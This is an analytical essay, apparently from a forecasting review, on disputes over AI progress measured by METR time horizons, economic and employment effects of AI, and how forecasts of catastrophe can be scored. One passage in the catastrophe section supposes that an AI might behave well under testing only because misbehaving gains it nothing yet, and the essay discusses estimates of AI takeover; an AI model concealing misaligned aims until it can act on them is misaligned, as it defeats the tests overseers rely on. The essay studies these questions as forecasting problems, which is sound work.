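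### Who stayed put, and who had already moved

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' use of AI. If the trends had held, the best models in September would have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success, but the companies' figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Even when compared model by model, the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times too high. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in real-world use also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

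This is the best public evidence against a rapid take-off, but it doesn't directly contradict METR. It comes from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may be ahead of them. Employees also ask for things that no model or person could deliver, and even a modest share of impossible requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Slow growth is harder to explain by impossible requests, because their share would have to rise.

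In September, Narayanan objected that handing tasks to AI is different from making faster progress. That objection is now somewhat weaker because METR tried to measure progress itself. His co-author Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's newer, open-ended tasks. Three weeks after METR's report, Erdil cited the shortage of evidence for a self-reinforcing loop, but he still gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029.

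Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, changed his views less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner. But he raises his odds of an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately, and thinks it "could still go either way".

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with many of the new forecasts but complains that people made them months late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR's report. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) asks what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz changed his own forecasts only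 slightly. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

He is right that evidence you expected should hardly move you. But a company about to sell shares has reason to describe fast progress whether or not it is happening, so an outside check deserves more weight than the company's own account. The public account was also less clear than he implies. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a much lower number. (In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),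 the evaluators also think it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.)

### When models outgrow the tests

Analysts calculate an AI's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which that rate falls to 50%. They need failures to fit the curve, and once a model solves nearly every task in the collection, very few tasks are left to show where its limit is.

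In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that forecast looked too low by March, when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 3.6 doublings above the lower one, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. An estimate this imprecise can't show whether progress sped up in the previous quarter.

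Longer tasks help, but to time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay skilled people for a month each. It therefore often estimates the human time for long tasks instead, and errors in those estimates directly affect the AI's score.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 26 AIs and 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons would seem to grow faster as models passed through the easier range, even if AI were improving steadily.

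METR's update of 20 November tries to deal with these problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

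These results complicate the lesson of the 2025 pilot, whose superforecasters would have taken AI's success at month-long, open-ended research as a sign that acceleration was coming. METR found that the pace of research had doubled at Anthropic, even though the company's publicly available models still do badly at a basic piece of research design. Anthropic's internal models may be better at it, or research may be able to speed up considerably while people still supply the judgement. If the second explanation is right, AI's mastery of long projects would come too late to serve as a warning.

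### What would separate compounding from a one-time gain in 2027

A doubled pace is compatible with both sides' views of what comes next. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, the labour increases total research effort despite limited computing power for experiments, and the effort produces better AI. METR's findings make him much more confident about the first stage, because AI provided more labour than he expected. He changed his mind only slightly about how much limited computing power holds back research. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that extra labour barely helps, but a limit could still appear at several times today's pace. He also now thinks that research effort improves AI slightly more readily than he had believed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year,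 though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

The sceptical reading is that Anthropic has had a one-time gain. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributed the fast progress of 2024–2025 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a small share of their computing power. The author's best guess was a slowdown in 2026–27. A single unusually large model can also produce a one-time gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, suggests that the jump may be temporary if Anthropic used more computing power than its trend would predict.

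METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but they fit a jump followed by a steeper line well. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and then a line 1.63 times as steep as before. If this is right, the jump and the steeper line are both real, but neither shows that the line will keep getting steeper.

Only a further change of pace can show that. The same post gives AECI's recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies a pace of about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table projects three possibilities from October 2026. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the pace starts at twice the old pace and doubles again over the year.

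| What happened in 2025–26 | AECI points gained by October 2027 | First and second half of that year |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time jump | About 15 | 7 or 8 in each |
| A lasting but steady speed-up | About 29 | 14 or 15 in each |
| The start of compounding | About 43 | 18, then 25 |

A return to a gain of 15 points would be strong evidence against compounding. A gain of 29 would be harder to interpret, because Cotra's argument implies that even holding progress steady at double the pace requires increasing help from AI as ideas get harder to find. The clearest sign of compounding would be much faster progress in the second half than in the first, without a matching rise in computing power.

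One big model could produce the same pattern. If progress that would have taken eight months at the old rate happened in two, the gain would be 7 or 8 points above trend, about the same as the difference between 18 and 25. Analysts would therefore need to compare models trained with similar amounts of computing power, using figures that companies rarely publish. They would also need tests hard enough for the new models, and some results from the messy work that Naam describes. If real-world horizons inside the companies stayed at a few minutes while AECI rose by 43 points, the index would be more likely than the horizons to be misleading.

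The pilot's own question sets a similar standard. If AECI is a fair guide to effective compute and the old pace matches that of 2018–2024, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026. To fit six years' worth into two, it would have to make four more years' worth by October 2027, so its average pace would have to double again.

METR needed about a year of data after October 2025 to estimate a doubling, and its interval still ran from a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. If a second doubling began now, it would take until late 2027 to establish it with similar confidence, and a smaller increase would take longer to establish. According to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI will probably have overtaken human researchers by late 2027.

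## Disputes about jobs, growth and the spread of AI

Two economists can agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about jobs. They may disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it, since firms have to buy the systems, reorganise work around them and sell the extra output, and each step can take years. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't show how soon hospitals, banks and factories will change. The economists may also disagree about the effect on hiring. If AI makes accounting much cheaper, clients might buy so much more of it that firms hire more accountants, or firms might do the same work with fewer. In METR's 2025 pilot, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about social effects even when both assumed the same acceleration.

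Published estimates of AI's economic effects vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios of economic growth as high as 18% a year. On jobs, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it eliminates. The camps disagree about how fast AI will improve and how much the barriers to adoption matter.

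### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

To separate these questions, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for economic forecasts under fixed assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

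- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

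On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. An ability counts in these scenarios only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms are using it yet.

Participants then forecast growth and labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They answered once with all possibilities in mind and again for each scenario. These are the median forecasts for about 2050, with the two groups of AI professionals combined:

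| Group | Annual growth, overall | Annual growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For the years to 2030, economists expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, in which AI outdoes people at most tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the typical economist expected slower growth than the United States had from 1951 to 1973, about 4% a year. Economists most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024.

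The forecasts for work are more dramatic. Labour force participation was 62% in February 2026. Economists' median forecasts have it falling to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario and to 59.2% in the slow one, largely because the population is ageing. The difference of about four points equals roughly 10 million people. The range around these medians is wide. For the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force.

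Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and the economists who responded were younger and less often cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed little. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards the past. It closed before most of 2026's surprises, including *We Must Act Now*, a July warning about an economic transformation. The warning had nearly 2,000 signatories within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

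Newer evidence of AI progress might not have changed the economic forecasts much, though. When LEAP asked its own panel similar questions in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two panels' economic forecasts.

Groups with similar forecasts still disagreed about some policies. A federal job guarantee had the support of 57% of the public but only 14% of economists. Retraining for displaced workers had between 69% and 79% support in every group.

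### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Korinek could accept much of each other's reasoning and still reach different forecasts, because they have different AI systems in mind. Karger and colleagues tested the claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how much they differ.

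A small invented example shows how this works. Carla expects growth of 3.6% and Dev expects 2.4%. There are two scenarios, rapid AI progress and anything slower, and within each scenario both forecasters have a standard deviation of one percentage point around their central estimate. Their disagreement could come from either of two sources:

- They disagree about AI. Both expect 4% growth if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, but Carla puts the chance of rapid progress at 80% and Dev puts it at 20%.
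- They disagree about the economy. Both give rapid progress a 50% chance, but Carla expects 4.6% growth with it and 2.6% without, while Dev expects 3.4% and 1.4%.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Carla's and Dev's overall forecasts are each 0.6 points from their average of 3%, so their disagreement contributes 0.6², or 0.36, in both cases. The decomposition shows where that 0.36 comes from. The last column gives the real result for the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

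| Source of the spread | Carla and Dev disagree about AI | Carla and Dev disagree about the economy | Economists' actual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 | 78.7% |
| Different growth forecasts for the same scenario | 0 | 0.36 | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.64 | 1.00 | 4.9% |
| Different probabilities for the scenarios | 0.36 | 0 | 0.3% |
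| Total | 2.00 | 2.36 | 100% |

Among real economists, disagreement about what AI would do to the economy accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. For labor force participation in 2050, the shares are 39.7% and 0.2%. But the largest part of the spread in growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what will happen even once they know the scenario, rather than from disagreement between them.

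The result partly follows from the economists' modest expectations. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it at least a 20% chance. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference changes the overall forecast by only about 0.1 points. Among people who think rapid progress would bring 20% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than two points. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people with much more extreme expectations, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

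Some of the apparent disagreement about the economy may also be disagreement about AI. Two people who both assume the rapid scenario can still picture different AI capabilities, for instance if one doubts that robots will keep up with software. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because participants who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so it can't measure disagreement over which of those two is more likely.

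### The case for slow diffusion, and the replies

If economists mostly disagree about what capable AI would do, much depends on how quickly it spreads. The best-known argument that it will spread slowly comes from Narayanan and Kapoor and has four main steps.

They begin by separating AI methods, the products built with them, and people's adoption of those products. Each develops on its own timescale, and benchmarks measure only the methods. A model that passes a law exam still has to become a tool that lawyers find useful. People who expect faster change reply that a sufficiently general AI could skip the product stage. If it can read the same emails and use the same software as an employee, nobody has to design a product for each job. Even Patel accepts that current models can't do this reliably.

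The next premise is that adoption lags decades behind capability where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators demand evidence of safety. This is plausible for medicine and aviation but less so for marketing or customer service. These demands also don't slow AI research, where the developer and the user are the same company. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin before most of the economy had adopted AI, although any drug the AI designed would still need clinical trials.

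Their third premise is that people and organisations change their habits slowly. In a slide presentation, Narayanan points out that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. The reply is that competition can make them change faster, since new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that don't.

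French data support both sides. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, which is rapid for a technology that became widely available in late 2022. But only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. The roughly 7,000 firms surveyed expect larger gains within three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. Genre and Parpais conclude that adoption is now less of an obstacle than learning to use AI well. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having a technology and changing how work is done.

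Finally, they argue that slow adoption also slows invention. AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did on real roads. Developers therefore need people to use their products before they can improve them. Mathematics is a counterexample, since AI reached the Millennium Prize problems without developers having to wait for customers. But few jobs offer a test as clear as a computer-checked proof, and it may take months to find out whether a business plan or a lesson was any good.

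*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Some growth models show how AI could break with the earlier pattern. If AI automates both production and research, more output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas and still more output, and growth keeps accelerating. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of such explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, provided that AI can replace human labour across most of the economy.

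### Young workers and the missing comparison

Employment data might be a better test, because they already show changes in young workers' employment. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do.

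Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses in total employment. Firms are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs but are not dismissing more of them.

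The main rival explanation is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9.1 points. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for that last estimate runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none.

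This adjustment may remove too much, because AI may affect graduates mainly by doing the kind of work they learned at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them, a pattern that interest rates or a general graduate slump wouldn't explain. However, exposed and unexposed jobs were already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers present their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

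France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study of more than 1,500 occupations by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the study's main figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and others. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, so there may simply be fewer vacancies for newcomers.

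Remote work could explain some of the French result. Jobs that can be done from home are also easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out, and a firm might have cut junior hiring because beginners are hard to train remotely. In the American data, however, adjusting for remote work alone narrows the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

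Danish researchers could check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that cut back on young workers, which occupational data can't show. Karger and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but no link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. That suggests weaker demand or some other economy-wide change, but it doesn't rule out AI. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later, or it might lose business to a competitor that already uses it.

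In 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a general slump. But a slump could hide a smaller effect of AI, so this result doesn't settle the dispute either.

In all these countries the data arrived quickly, but nobody can observe the same labour market without AI. More years of data will weaken some rival explanations, because a gap caused by the pandemic or high interest rates should eventually close. Separating the effects of AI from those of education will be harder, because exposed occupations will probably still employ more graduates than others. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time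 has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

### How many years would separate 2.5% growth from 4%?

Growth statistics avoid the problem of choosing which workers to compare, but they fluctuate from year to year. When Karger and colleagues pooled forecasts from economists and AI professionals, the median for 2050 in the rapid scenario was 4% growth a year. If the economy's underlying growth rate jumped from 2.5% to 4%, how long would it take to notice?

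The answer depends on how far growth in a single year typically strays from its underlying rate. Two percentage points is a reasonable rough figure for the United States in recent decades, including recessions. If each year's deviation is independent of the last, the average over *n* years typically strays by 2/√*n* points. An observer could decide that growth has risen if the average is above 3.25%, halfway between the two rates. To be wrong only 5% of the time, whichever rate is true, that halfway point must be 1.645 standard deviations of the average away from each rate:

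0.75 = 1.645 × 2/√*n*, so *n* = (1.645 × 2/0.75)² ≈ 19 years

The wait is shorter if growth is steadier or the observer accepts more mistakes.

| Typical yearly deviation | Years needed for a 10% chance of error | Years needed for a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 points | 7 | 11 |
| 2 points | 12 | 19 |

Quarterly figures would hardly help, because average growth over a period depends only on the size of the economy at its start and end. The wait would be shorter if recoveries made up for recessions, since deviations would partly cancel out, and longer if growth changed gradually. If growth rose evenly from 2.5% to 4% over ten years, and yearly deviations were again two points, reaching the 5% standard would take about 25 years from the start of the rise. Economists alone expected 3.5% in the rapid scenario, and telling that apart from 2.5% would take about 43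 years.

Even then, the statistics would show only that growth had risen, and researchers would still have to work out whether AI was the cause. Explosive growth would be much easier to detect. With the same fluctuations, a single year of 10% growth would rule out an underlying rate of 2.5%.

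## Disputes about catastrophe, and scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Each year of growth statistics brings economists slightly closer to knowing whether AI has changed the economy, but a year without an AI catastrophe is much weaker evidence about the risk of one. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, the final medians of the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. If both spread the risk evenly over the years, the worried forecaster expects about a 0.3% chance of catastrophe in any one year. The worried forecaster would then give ten years without a catastrophe a 97% chance, and the sceptic would consider them almost certain, for a likelihood ratio of 1.03. After those ten years, an observer who had started out trusting both equally would give the sceptic about a 51% chance of being right.

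Each year without a catastrophe counts more against someone who expects one soon than against someone who expects one later. Christiano recently put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%. If he repeated that figure every year for five years and no takeover happened, the record would favour, by 1.6 to 1, a rival who had said 1% each time. But some of these warnings are conditional. Kokotajlo's applies only if AI companies don't slow down substantially, so if they do, the absence of a catastrophe in 2029 won't count against him.

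### Twenty-five years without a nuclear attack

Forecasts of nuclear war show how a record with no catastrophes can mislead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting long-range forecasts about world politics in the 1980s. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues re-examined the answers that 34 people gave in 1997 when asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Eleven of the 34 were experts on the spread of nuclear weapons.

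| | Proliferation experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the first 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| For 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| For 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| For 100 years | 40% | 42% |
| Brier score so far (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Brier score if someone had used a weapon by 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Brier score if someone had first used one between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

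The experts scored far better than everyone else. But their average forecast implied an 89% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack, and everyone else's implied 82%, so the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is only 1.09. The experts scored well mainly because they gave a low probability to something that didn't happen, and a single attack would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that a sudden disaster will displace the top-ranked forecasters whenever experts rated the risk lower than people in general did. For such subjects they recommend logarithmic scoring, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

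A nuclear attack would probably leave people to score the forecasts, but human extinction would not. This gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. Someone who believes the chance is 20% but reports 0% will get a perfect score in every future where anyone is keeping score. Many existential catastrophes would leave survivors, who could settle the argument by recording that the pessimists were right, but that would be too late to help anyone choose a policy.

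A bet can avoid the problem if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic gives the worried person 100 euros today and gets back a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction in that time, and so of never having to repay, should be willing to promise up to 125 euros. That is interest of about 2.3% a year, which many people would accept on an ordinary loan, so the bet would reveal little about either person's beliefs unless the expected danger was much larger or much closer.

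### Why tests and arguments leave people unconvinced

Researchers can test how today's AI behaves, but pessimists doubt that good behaviour in a weak system will carry over to a strong one. A system that people can easily switch off might behave well because its aims match theirs, or because it would not yet gain anything by misbehaving. It would pass the test in either case, so a pass does little to show which explanation is right.

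Koçak and colleagues set out this dispute by comparing the arguments of Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy says that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more while it modifies itself. He argues that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but not from an existential one. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and countermeasures to develop alongside it, as they have for earlier technologies. If someone builds a manipulative AI, for instance, people's own AI assistants could block it the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

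The best reply to the pessimists is that AI progress will be gradual. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, this year's models are a fair guide to how next year's will behave, and developers can find mistakes while they are still small. The argument gets weaker as the capability gains between generations get larger, so it depends on how fast AI will advance, which the two sides also dispute.

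The two groups may also weigh theoretical argument differently. In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics asked for demonstrations where the concerned group was willing to rely on theory. Koçak and colleagues looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement. On existential risk, 40% of these were about causes and 26% about forecasts, while only 19% were about current facts. One optimistic causal claim, which nobody can check by looking it up, is that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because people designed it and it did not evolve.

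A finding by Koçak and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation. Within any one topic, optimists and pessimists use a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. If pessimists relied more on theory, their arguments should contain more causal claims. Koçak and colleagues also think that research and well-chosen tests can narrow causal disagreements. The two sides may use the same kinds of premise but differ in how far they trust a long chain of them, which a count of premises can't show. Testing a causal claim on today's AI also raises the same doubt about whether the result will hold for stronger systems.

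### Trusting people with good short-run records

If nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe, a decision-maker might instead trust people who have been right about other things. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether this would help, using the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by 2025. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

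The study could have missed a weak link, because with 169 participants a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be significant. The questions also covered only about three years. The institute plans to check again in 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

On the AI questions, the domain experts, who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, also gave higher probabilities to the benchmark results that occurred. That is a reason to take their forecasts of capabilities more seriously. But the chance of catastrophe also depends on whether people can control very capable systems and recover from mistakes, and the benchmark results didn't test the experts' judgement of that. Similarly, the events that have kept fairly close to the pace in *AI 2027* don't include a takeover, so they don't test that part of the scenario.

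Scores on short-run forecasts measure skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, about the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. A minister could use these scores to keep poor forecasters off an advisory panel, but not to decide whether the risk of catastrophe is closer to 0.1% or 20%.

### Records that run for decades

Longer records would be more relevant, but few exist. Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to grade, and that the agency that once measured the relevant quantity may have stopped doing so reliably. Unusually, Tetlock and colleagues wrote precise questions in 1988 and 1997 and could score the 25-year forecasts in 2022.

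Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Over 25 years, 12% of the possible nuclear declarations and 23% of the possible border changes happened.

Experts on proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their better score didn't come just from raising more alarms. On the border questions, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 for experts and 0.092 for the rest).

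Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate further ahead, and accuracy fell faster for borders than for proliferation. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the average Brier score for proliferation and 0.005 for borders, so 25-year forecasts scored about 0.04 worse than 5-year forecasts on proliferation and 0.10 worse on borders. Part of that decline was unavoidable, because more can change in 25 years than in 5.

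These results come from a small exercise. Participants spent only about a minute on each country, and the scale offered nothing between 0% and 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. They have shown that forecasting skill over 25 years is possible, but not that it is common.

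It is hard to say which of the two subjects AI catastrophe resembles. Specialists can track chips and data centres much as they can centrifuges, so they may well be better at forecasting which countries will build advanced AI. But there is no precedent from which anyone could have learned how a superintelligent system would behave. The long-range scores do measure truth, since the events either happened or didn't, and a government could give some weight to specialists when planning for the spread of AI. It has much less reason to trust their forecasts of extinction.

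An adviser can check whether long-range forecasts are consistent before the outcome is known. Someone who sees a steady 10% chance of an event in every five-year period should give it a 41% chance over 25 years, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most of Tetlock's participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave too low a probability for later dates by this standard. The proliferation experts came closest to meeting it, and they were also the more accurate group. The same check works for AI forecasts. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% by 2035 and also at 3% by 2100 must believe that the danger almost disappears after 2035, and should be able to explain why. Forecasts that pass this check can still be wrong.

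### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters with good records on other subjects still haven't had their forecasts of catastrophe scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. The main method is reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes and tests. The organisers recruit people with strong records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median.

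Suppose the question is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and each forecaster's prize shrinks with the square of the distance, in percentage points, between their forecast and the other team's median. If that median is 4%, Mia's forecast of 3% earns a penalty of 1 and Noah's forecast of 15% earns a penalty of 121. Mia wins the larger prize, although nobody knows the true probability.

Mia doesn't know the other team's median when she answers. If she expects its members to study the evidence carefully, she can best guess their conclusion by studying the evidence carefully herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it.

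Other answers can also become Schelling points. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. Someone making no effort would answer zero, someone doing a quick search would answer 100 million, and someone doing serious modelling would answer 500 million. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing theirs. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, the only stable answer is 500 million.

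Forecasters can exploit the method by doing little work, colluding with a friend on the other team, or ignoring good evidence that they think the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues propose large teams to address the last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

On AI risk, a more serious problem arises when forecasters expect the other team to be biased. Karger and colleagues assume that superforecasters' leanings are hard to guess, but in this dispute anyone can look them up. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at about 0.4%. If Noah expects a team of superforecasters to repeat that figure, he maximises his prize by writing 0.4% instead of his real estimate of 15%. The method would then reproduce a published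 opinion that looked like a new one.

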